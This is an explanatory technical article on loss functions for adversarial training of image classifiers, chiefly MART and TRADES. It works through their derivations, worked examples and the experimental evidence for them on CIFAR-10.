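# Misclassification-aware and margin-based losses for adversarial training

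## What does adversarial training minimise, and why would anyone change its loss?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually one for images, to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. It generates altered images while the network is learning and trains the network on them. Researchers mostly test it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, a network trained in the ordinary way labels 94.78% of the test images correctly. If an attacker can shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a 0 to 255 scale, a change that people hardly notice, the same network's accuracy falls to 0.0%. The top-ranked network, from 2024, was adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and labels 73.71% correctly under attack.

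In its original form, adversarial training applies the same loss, the number that training minimises, to every image. From 2018 onwards, several groups proposed modifications of this loss that treat images differently, depending on whether the network already gets them wrong or how easily its answer can be changed.

### The classifier and the min-max objective

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ takes an image $x$ and outputs one raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class $k$. The class with the largest logit is its prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

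$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is 0.11 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives 0.1. The goal is to reduce the number of errors, but most small adjustments of $\theta$ leave that number unchanged, so it offers no slope to descend. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that minimising the number of errors is NP-hard in general. Cross-entropy is therefore used as a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count.

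An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The limit, epsilon ($\epsilon$), needs a way of measuring size, and the most common choice is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual epsilon is 8/255, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one objective, which over $n$ training images reads:

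$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds, for each image, the perturbation $\delta_i$ within the limit that makes the cross-entropy as large as possible. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make that worst-case loss small. In the literature, "standard adversarial training" means minimising cross-entropy on these perturbed images at one fixed epsilon.

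### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). A single update on CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images and add to each a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
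3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss. Then clip any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original image back to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the resulting images, and change $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers it.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}),\; x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon\big)$$

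with step size $\alpha$ = 2/255. Take a pixel with the value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 107, then to 109, which the clipping turns into 108, and there it stays.

The method is slow because the seven rounds add seven gradient computations to every update. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

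Step 5 treats the perturbed image as fixed, although it depends on the parameters that the step changes. The justification is Danskin's theorem from optimisation, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, since common networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues argue from experiment instead. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together with no outliers. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks would rarely find a perturbation with a much higher loss than PGD had found.

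### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in the paper behind the RobustBench leaderboard that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images it fails to break. A better attack might break more of them, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it means little unless the attack is named.

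Three attacks recur in this literature. PGD-20 is the procedure above with twenty steps, run on test images. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, replaces cross-entropy with the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, and robustness researchers usually maximise this difference with PGD. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

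Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, even for a sound defence. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network, with 50.0% robust accuracy under seven PGD steps, 45.8% under twenty and 46.8% under a 30-step CW attack. Croce and Hein later measured 44.04% under AutoAttack for a network trained by the same method, with a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

Those last two figures divide the 10,000 test images into three groups. The network misclassifies 1,286 images without any attack. It classifies another 4,310 correctly until AutoAttack perturbs them. The remaining 4,404 stay correctly classified under all four of AutoAttack's attacks, though a stronger attack might change some of them. Zhang and colleagues call the first two groups natural error and boundary error, and robust error is their sum.

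### Two senses of "margin"

Boundary error comes from images that lie too close to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the network's predicted class changes. An image's input margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. This is the distance to the boundary for a correctly classified image and zero for a misclassified one. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative for a misclassified image.

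A classifier with two classes and two input values shows how far these can come apart. Let the first class have the logit $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and the second the logit 0, so that for an image of the first class the logit margin is simply $s$. As the MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, explain, the worst l-infinity perturbation of a linear model moves every input by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. That changes the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm $\|w\|_1$. The score reaches zero when $\epsilon = |s|/\|w\|_1$, and this is the input margin. For the input (0.6, 0.4), three such classifiers give:

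| Weights and bias | Logit margin | l1 norm of weights | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1), −1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| (6, −2), −2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), −0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, moving the input by 0.1 to (0.5, 0.5) brings the score to zero. The second classifier is the first with everything doubled. It makes the same decisions and no input is any safer, but its logit margin is twice as large and its cross-entropy on this input drops from 0.51 to 0.37. A loss can therefore fall without the boundary moving. The third classifier has the same logit margin as the first but four times the input margin.

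In a deep network, gradients replace the weights in this formula. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes the usual first-order estimate of the input margin, which divides the difference between two logits by the l1 norm of the difference between their gradients with respect to the pixels. Those gradients vary from image to image, so the ratio between the logit margin and the input margin varies too. The logit margin is a tempting substitute because it takes only one pass through the network, while the exact input margin is intractable for deep networks.

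How well the logit margin stands in for the input margin depends on the network. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) estimated the input margins of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a range of robustly trained networks, then compared the ranking of images by input margin with their ranking by logit margin. (The paper measures the logit margin from the predicted class, so it is never negative.) For most networks the two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, where 1 means the same order. Agreement was clearly weaker for two networks, both trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins. One of those methods was MMA, discussed below.

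### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues changed the loss for all images at once, without distinguishing between them. Their method, TRADES, starts from the split into natural and boundary error and gives each part a term of its own. In the form in which later papers usually write it, the loss for one image is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

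Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second looks for the nearby image on which the network's output differs most from its output on the clean one, and penalises that difference. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, so a "$\lambda$ of 6" in later papers is their $1/\lambda = 6$.)

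Raising the weight increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues obtained 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under PGD-20 with a weight of 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with a weight of 6. PGD with 1,000 steps lowered the 56.61% only to 56.43%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08% in Croce and Hein's later test.

The correct label $y$ appears only in the first term. The penalty in the second term discourages the network's prediction from changing near an image, whether or not that prediction is correct. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the second term alone encourages it to classify every nearby image as a dog too.

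### One limit and one weight for every image

Standard adversarial training gives every image the same epsilon and the same factor $1/n$ in the average. TRADES does the same and adds one more weight, which is also the same for every image. Treating all images alike may not be sensible, given the three groups above.

An adversarial example is defined as a change that turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the definition does not fit an image that the network already misclassifies. PGD still raises the loss on such an image, and the network then trains on a harder version of an image it already gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou et al., 2020) observes that most variants of adversarial training ignore the distinction between correctly classified and misclassified images, in both the attack and the training.

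By contrast, no perturbation of 8/255 changes the answer for an image far from the boundary, and the network could perhaps tolerate a larger limit there. For an ambiguous image, 8/255 may be too large. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argue in *MMA Training* that images differ in their intrinsic robustness and that using one epsilon for all of them throughout training is "likely suboptimal". They add that the choice of epsilon is somewhat arbitrary, and that too small a value leaves the network fragile while too large a value reduces accuracy.

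Images with equal weights can still influence training unequally. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The gradient's magnitude is therefore 0.01 for an adversarial image with $p_y = 0.99$ and 0.8 for one with $p_y = 0.2$, so cross-entropy already emphasises hard images. Anyone who proposes a new loss has to show that this emphasis is wrong or too weak, and that a different one makes the network more robust rather than just changing which attacks work on it.

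Wang and colleagues proposed MART (misclassification aware adversarial training), which puts extra emphasis on images that the network gets wrong. Ding and colleagues proposed MMA (max-margin adversarial) training, which gives each correctly classified image its own epsilon, equal to its current input margin. Both papers were published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020, although MMA training had first appeared as a preprint in 2018. Instance reweighting, which multiplies each image's loss by a number reflecting how vulnerable the image is, followed soon afterwards. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2021) gives images more weight the closer they are to the decision boundary.

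## Why did MART's authors single out misclassified examples?

A gap in the definition of an adversarial example motivated MART. The definition covers only images that the network classifies correctly, but adversarial training also perturbs misclassified images. Wang and colleagues call the resulting adversarial examples "undefined".

The definition alone does not show whether this is a mistake, since a network might still learn something useful from a perturbed version of an image it misclassifies. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment to test whether correctly classified and misclassified images contribute equally to robustness.

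### The subset experiment

They first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using an epsilon of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. The trained network classified 87% of the unperturbed training images correctly. The remaining 13%, about 6,500 images, formed the misclassified set. For comparison, they selected an equal number of correctly classified images.

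They then retrained the same network several times. Each time they changed the treatment of one of the two sets, while all other images went through the standard procedure. They measured robust accuracy on the test images with PGD-20, and tried three changes:

- **No perturbation.** The images in the set enter training in their original form.
- **A weak attack.** The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, replaces the ten steps of PGD.
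- **A KL penalty.** PGD still perturbs the images, but the loss gains the KL term from TRADES.

| Change | Applied to the misclassified set | Applied to the correctly classified set |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robust accuracy drops drastically | Slight effect |
| FGSM instead of PGD | Barely any effect | Robust accuracy tends to fall |
| KL penalty added | Robust accuracy rises significantly | Robust accuracy rises, but less |

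The table has words instead of numbers because Wang and colleagues published these results as curves over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They concluded that misclassified images matter more for robustness than correctly classified ones, and that for misclassified images, the loss in the outer minimisation matters much more than the attack strength in the inner maximisation.

The first two rows suggest that perturbing the misclassified images is essential, but how well they are perturbed seems unimportant. This may be because even one FGSM step can change an image by as much as the limit allows. The network then cannot fit the image using patterns that such a change would destroy, as it could if the image were unperturbed.

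### From the error count to a new risk

Wang and colleagues next wrote the distinction into the objective. They started from the error count itself, also called the 0-1 loss, and left the choice of smooth surrogates until afterwards. Let $h(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for image $x$, and let $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ordinary adversarial risk is

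$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i')\neq y_i\big)$$

This is the share of training images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. Let $\hat{x}_i$ be a perturbed image that attains the maximum. The derivation has three steps.

For a correctly classified image, the risk stays as it was:

$$R^+ = \mathbb{1}\big(h(\hat{x}_i)\neq y_i\big)$$

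For a misclassified image, they add a second term:

$$R^- = \mathbb{1}\big(h(\hat{x}_i)\neq y_i\big)+\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i)\neq h(\hat{x}_i)\big)$$

They reason that minimising the first term alone may be too hard when the network misclassifies the image even without a perturbation. The second term sets an easier goal of at least keeping the prediction the same when the image changes slightly.

The same term would add nothing new for a correctly classified image. There $h(x_i)=y_i$, so replacing $h(x_i)$ by $y_i$ turns $\mathbb{1}(h(x_i)\neq h(\hat{x}_i))$ into $\mathbb{1}(y_i\neq h(\hat{x}_i))$, which is the first term again. Including it would only count the same error twice. Wang and colleagues can therefore write a single formula for all images, in which the factor $\mathbb{1}(h(x_i)\neq y_i)$ switches the extra term on for misclassified images only:

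$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(h(\hat{x}_i)\neq y_i\big)+\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i)\neq h(\hat{x}_i)\big)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big(h(x_i)\neq y_i\big)\Big]$$

A photograph of a cat contributes 0 if the network classifies it correctly and no perturbation changes that. It contributes 1 if a perturbation changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", or if the network predicts "dog" for both the original and the perturbed image. It contributes 2 if the network predicts "dog" for the original and "truck" for the perturbed image.

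For a misclassified image, the first term always equals 1, because the unperturbed image lies within the limit and is already misclassified. Only the second term can change until the network classifies the clean image correctly. The risk does not fully determine the second term, because any misclassified image within the limit attains the maximum, including the original image, for which the second term is zero. To fix a value, training uses the perturbed image that PGD finds when it maximises cross-entropy.

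Dropping the extra term for correctly classified images is justified only for the error count. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the perturbed versions of two correctly classified images. Cross-entropy on the perturbed images is 0.51 in both cases, but if the clean probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the KL divergences are 0.23 and 0. With smooth losses, the KL term therefore adds information about correctly classified images too, and applying it to them improved robustness in the subset experiment. The decision to concentrate it on misclassified images rests on that experiment. The trainable MART loss applies this emphasis gradually, by weighting the KL penalty by one minus the clean probability of the correct class.

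### Misclassified images are also hard images

The misclassified set contained images that a network still got wrong after many passes over them. Many of these are probably atypical or ambiguous, and some may have the wrong label. The two sets therefore differed in difficulty as well as in whether the network classified them correctly. A third set, of images that the network only just got right, would have helped to separate the effect of difficulty from that of misclassification. Without it, the experiment cannot show that anything special happens when a prediction becomes wrong.

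Wang and colleagues also compared their result with an earlier finding that removing a small share of the training images does not reduce robustness. They inferred that this finding does not hold for misclassified images. But they had left those images unperturbed rather than removing them, which turns out to matter.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, a criterion close to Wang and colleagues'. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

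Their explanation is that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. When Lee and colleagues left the 5,000 hardest images out of training, the network classified almost none of them correctly under attack. Including them raised accuracy on these images to as much as 100%, but little of this carried over to new images. Giving the same 5,000 images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, whereas random labels on the 5,000 easiest images made it decline throughout training.

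The two sets of results are compatible. Training on an unperturbed hard image still pushes the network towards the image's label, and the network can respond by relying on fragile patterns. Removing the image removes that pressure. The drastic drop that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore be evidence that training on clean hard images does harm, rather than that training on their adversarial versions improves robustness much. This is a hypothesis, because neither group compared removing the images with leaving them unperturbed in the same experiment.

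### A fixed set and a changing one

The subset experiment used one trained network to fix the set of misclassified images before retraining. About 6,500 images therefore stayed unperturbed throughout retraining, even if the new network had learned to classify some of them correctly. The risk derived from this experiment instead uses the current network's mistakes, which change from one update to the next.

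In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the version in which the set of misclassified examples changes during training. They wanted to speed up adversarial training by using attack steps only on the images that need them. They divided each batch into images the current network misclassified, images it got right but an attack could break, and images that withstood the attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training with seven attack steps on every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts. With no attack on the misclassified images, the best result was about one point higher. With no attack on the breakable images, robust accuracy never exceeded 40%.

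On CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues used a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10. They gave misclassified images no attack steps, breakable images ten and the rest at most two. With two steps for the rest, TRADES scored 56.35% under PGD-20, against 56.61% without the change. MART rose from 57.39% to 58.74%. Much of that gain may come from the choice of baseline, since 57.39% is also the figure that Wang and colleagues published for MART at the last epoch, and their best checkpoint reached 58.56%. Because the images that withstood the attack also received fewer steps, the test does not isolate the misclassified ones. Even so, a drastic loss of robustness from leaving them unperturbed should have been visible, and there was none. (MMA training leaves misclassified images unperturbed as well.)

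The result for MART also raises the question of whether the KL penalty needs to act on misclassified images. An image that receives no attack steps is identical to its "adversarial" version, so the KL divergence between the two predictions is zero. In this variant, the penalty therefore no longer acted on the misclassified images, and PGD-20 accuracy did not drop.

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, later split the images in the same way while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. Perturbing all images gave higher robust accuracy than perturbing only the correctly classified ones, although training was less stable. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result, but single-step training has its own failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses. Gui and colleagues found that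 during such a collapse the single-step attack pushed most misclassified images into their correct class, making them easier instead of harder. Their accuracy result may therefore not carry over to training with ten PGD steps.

The evidence on the strength of the attack is more consistent. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, went further than replacing PGD with FGSM by reversing the direction of the attack on misclassified images. Suppose the decision boundary is the line $x_1+x_2=1$, and an image at (0.4, 0.4) lies below it but belongs above it. With a limit of 0.05 per coordinate, the usual attack moves the image to (0.35, 0.35), deeper into the wrong class. A3T raises the loss for the predicted class instead of the correct one, which moves the image to (0.45, 0.45), closer to the boundary. The network still trains on the correct label.

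With WideResNet-34-10, Altinisik and colleagues reported 54.59% accuracy under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint and 88.98% clean accuracy. Their figures for standard adversarial training, 52.68% and 87.30%, are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' paper. The two networks may therefore have been trained under different conditions, which makes the gain of about two points uncertain. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that misclassified images need a worst-case attack, and they support Wang and colleagues' claim that attack strength matters little for those images.

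### How strong is the evidence for the KL penalty?

MART depends most on the third row of the table, the improvement from the KL penalty, which is also the row most sensitive to the choice of attack. When robust accuracy falls under PGD-20, the attack has found perturbations that break the network, but when it rises, the network may be more robust or PGD may have become worse at finding such perturbations. Wang and colleagues tested the subsets only with PGD, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

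Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, ran a similar test with TRADES. They scored each CIFAR-10 training image by a running average of the probability that the network gave the correct class under attack. From the 50th epoch, they changed the weight of the KL penalty, normally 6, for either the 30% of images with the lowest scores or the 30% with the highest. Raising the weight on the high-scoring images improved robustness more, and reduced clean accuracy less, than raising it on the low-scoring ones. They therefore recommend emphasizing the high-scoring images, which is the opposite of MART's approach (discussed below).

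The two experiments conflict less than the recommendations do. Ge and colleagues needed a weight of 18 on the easy images to produce an effect about as large as a weight of 8 did on the hard ones. So the penalty had more effect per unit of weight on the hard images, much as Wang and colleagues had found. The difference lies in what each group measured. The subset experiment tracked only robust accuracy, so it could not show whether the penalty on misclassified images reduced clean accuracy by more than the gain in robustness justified.

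Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* that the penalty misguides the network when the clean prediction is wrong, because it pulls the adversarial prediction towards that wrong prediction. They ranked test images by loss and showed that an adversarially trained network's accuracy falls faster on the higher-loss half as the attack grows stronger. This confirms that such images are fragile, but it does not test the penalty. MART's loss on the perturbed image also still pulls towards the correct label, which opposes the wrong guidance.

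Dong and colleagues replaced the clean prediction in the penalty with the prediction on an image perturbed to lower its loss. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their method scored 49.11% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.04% for MART and 47.68% for standard adversarial training. Their method also averages predictions over epochs and shares perturbations within a class, so the corrected target may not account for all of the one-point advantage over MART.

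## How does the MART loss work, term by term?

The risk that Wang and colleagues derived uses three indicators: whether the network misclassifies the perturbed image, whether its predictions on the original and perturbed images differ, and whether it misclassifies the original. MART replaces each indicator with a smooth quantity that gradient descent can reduce. Let $p$ and $q$ be the softmax probabilities on the original image $x$ and its perturbed version $\hat{x}$, and let $y$ be the correct class.

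| Indicator in the risk | Replacement in the loss |
|---|---|
| Perturbed image misclassified | Boosted cross-entropy on $q$ |
| Predictions on the two images differ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the penalty from TRADES |
| Original image misclassified | The weight $1-p_y$ |

The first replacement stands alone, and the other two are multiplied together, just as in the risk. The loss for one image is

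$$-\log q_y-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}q_k\Big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1-p_y)$$

The first two terms form the boosted cross-entropy. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is the same for every image. Wang and colleagues used 5 for their main comparisons and 6 for their ablations, in which they removed or swapped parts of the loss.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) describes MART as a hybrid of standard adversarial training and TRADES. Like standard adversarial training, MART computes a classification loss on the perturbed image, and like TRADES, it adds a KL penalty. Unlike TRADES, MART uses the original image only in the penalty and its weight.

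### The boosted cross-entropy

Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to fit adversarial examples because the decision boundary becomes more complicated, so they used larger networks. Wang and colleagues cite that finding as their reason for a stronger loss. Plain cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. The added term, $-\log(1-\max_{k\neq y}q_k)$, grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class, so the loss also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed.

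With two classes, the boosted loss is just twice the cross-entropy, because the only wrong class has probability $1-q_y$ and the added term therefore equals $-\log q_y$. With ten classes and $q_y=0.5$, cross-entropy is 0.693 however the other half is distributed. If all of it is on one wrong class, the added term is also 0.693. If it is spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the added term is only 0.057. In the first case the two classes are tied and a tiny change could flip the prediction, while in the second the correct class is well ahead of every other class.

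The added term never exceeds the cross-entropy, since $1-\max_{k\neq y}q_k$ is at least $q_y$. Boosted cross-entropy therefore lies between one and two times the ordinary cross-entropy.

Suppose a network with three classes, the first of them correct, gives the perturbed image probabilities (0.1, 0.85, 0.05). The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the three logits is (−0.9, 0.85, 0.05), and training moves each logit in the opposite direction. The added term contributes (−0.57, 0.85, −0.28), for a total of (−1.47, 1.70, −0.23). It doubles the downward push on the strongest wrong class, whatever the probabilities. Training now raises the third class's logit, even though that class is also wrong. This happens whenever the strongest wrong class holds more than half of the probability, because the added term falls when probability moves from that class to any other, including another wrong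 one.

Wang and colleagues describe this form as a simple boost that worked well in their experiments, and they did not derive it from the risk. They add that other boosted losses could work too, and note a similar idea in the CW attack. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reuses the boosted loss unchanged but gives each image its own perturbation limit, which is zero for misclassified images. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different margin-maximising variant and reports that several adversarial training methods improved when this variant replaced plain cross-entropy.

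### The penalty and its weight

The weight $1-p_y$ is a soft measure of whether the network misclassifies the original image. Wang and colleagues chose it because a yes-or-no indicator has no useful gradient for the optimiser. When the network misclassifies an image, the probability $p_y$ of the correct class is at most 0.5, so the weight is at least 0.5.

A correctly classified image can get a larger weight than a misclassified one. With ten classes, a network can classify an image correctly with $p_y=0.3$ if no other class reaches 0.3, and this image gets a weight of 0.7. An image with 0.45 on the correct class and 0.5 on a wrong one is misclassified, but its weight is only 0.55. The weight therefore measures low confidence in the correct class, which often accompanies misclassification, and it changes continuously as a prediction goes from right to wrong.

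Two images, again with three classes and the first one correct, show how the parts combine when $\lambda=5$.

| | Misclassified image | Correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities $p$ | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Adversarial probabilities $q$ | (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| Cross-entropy on $q$ | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| Added term | 1.897 | 0.511 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 4.200 | 1.204 |
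| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.072 | 0.194 |
| Weight $1-p_y$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.288 | 0.194 |
| Total loss | 4.488 | 1.398 |

Before weighting, the KL divergence is larger for the correctly classified image, because the attack changed its probabilities more. With the same factor of 5 for both images, TRADES would give a penalty of 0.360 for the misclassified image and 0.971 for the correctly classified one. MART's weight reverses that order, so the misclassified image gets the larger penalty. The penalty is still only 6% of the misclassified image's loss and 14% of the other's, and most of the difference between the two losses comes from the boosted cross-entropy.

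Because the weight depends on the network's parameters, training can lower the penalty either by moving either prediction closer to the other or by raising the correct class's probability on the original image. Raising that probability partly makes up for the missing cross-entropy on clean images, though only weakly when the KL divergence is small. In the misclassified example, raising $p_y$ by 0.01 lowers the penalty by about 0.004 through the weight.

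Yang and colleagues weight the same penalty by $1-q_y$, so the weight depends on the probability under attack. The misclassified image above would have a weight of 0.9, and the other image's weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Their method puts more weight on images that are hard to classify under attack, while MART emphasizes those that are hard even without one. They report that their version, which also uses an ordinary classification loss on clean images, is more accurate and more robust than MART.

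### The training loop

MART finds the perturbed images as standard adversarial training does, by running PGD on the plain cross-entropy, here with ten steps. Unlike standard adversarial training, it then runs the network on both $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which gives $p$ and $q$, and updates the weights to lower the MART loss averaged over the batch. The extra pass for the original images adds little computation compared with the ten attack steps. MART attacks all images with equal strength, although the subset experiment had suggested that a weak attack would be enough for the misclassified ones.

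MART's attack maximises plain cross-entropy, while training minimises a different loss. This mismatch need not do harm, but cross-entropy is not an ideal target for an attack. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example. Suppose there are ten classes and two reachable perturbations. Under the first, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the prediction is correct but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Under the second, the correct class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, and the network never trains on the second. An attack that maximises boosted cross-entropy would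 make the same choice, because the values are 2.31 and 1.43.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, while the defender keeps minimising an upper bound on the error such as cross-entropy. In their experiments, training this way gave robustness comparable to standard methods without robust overfitting, in which test robustness falls late in training while training robustness still rises. Their two-perturbation example is constructed, so we can't infer from it how often PGD makes this mistake on a real network. Wang and colleagues mention that MART could use other attack losses, but the only alternative in their ablations was KL divergence, which brought no benefit.

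### Does the loss bound the risk?

Researchers usually choose a surrogate loss that never falls below the error count, so that a small loss guarantees few errors. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ has this property. When a prediction is wrong, the correct class has probability at most 0.5, so cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ and the ratio is at least 1.

No fixed multiple of the KL divergence is an upper bound on the indicator. Suppose the clean probabilities are (0.10, 0.46, 0.44) and the adversarial ones are (0.10, 0.44, 0.46), with the first class correct. The prediction moves from one wrong class to another, so the indicator equals 1, but the KL divergence is about 0.0009. The divergence approaches zero as the two wrong classes approach a tie, while the indicator stays at 1. Yang and colleagues derived their own loss from an upper bound on the robust error, and they remark that no such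 theoretical explanation of MART is available.

The boosted cross-entropy turns out to make up for this. When the network misclassifies the perturbed image, the largest wrong probability $m$ is at least $q_y$. It follows that

$$q_y(1-m)\;\le\; m(1-m)\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{4}$$

and boosted cross-entropy, which is $-\log\big(q_y(1-m)\big)$, is at least $\log 4$. Divided by $\log 2$, that is at least 2, the most that the risk can charge for one image. In the example above the boosted term alone is 2.92, or 4.2 after division. Plain cross-entropy would not have been enough. Near a three-way tie it is about $\log 3$, or 1.58 after division, while the risk can be 2.

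The KL penalty matters in one remaining case, when the network misclassifies the original image but classifies the perturbed one correctly. The risk is then 1, but boosted cross-entropy can be small. A true worst-case perturbation never causes this, but PGD might, since it can fail to make a hard image harder. Take two classes, the first of them correct, with clean probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and adversarial probabilities (0.83, 0.17). With $\lambda=5$ the loss is 1.14, which is above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\lambda=1$ it is 0.53, so the bound fails.

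So at the value of $\lambda$ that Wang and colleagues used, the rescaled loss bounds their risk at the perturbed image they train on. The KL penalty contributes little to this bound, because even with $\lambda=0$, boosted cross-entropy would bound the risk on every image whose perturbed version the network gets wrong. The case for the penalty therefore has to come from experiments.

### What calibration and consistency theory adds

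An upper bound can be loose, and the classifier with the lowest loss may not be the one with the fewest errors. A surrogate loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum always drives the error to its minimum. Calibration is the same requirement applied to each input separately. For ordinary classification, with no restriction on the classifier, the two properties are equivalent, and common losses such as the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) have both.

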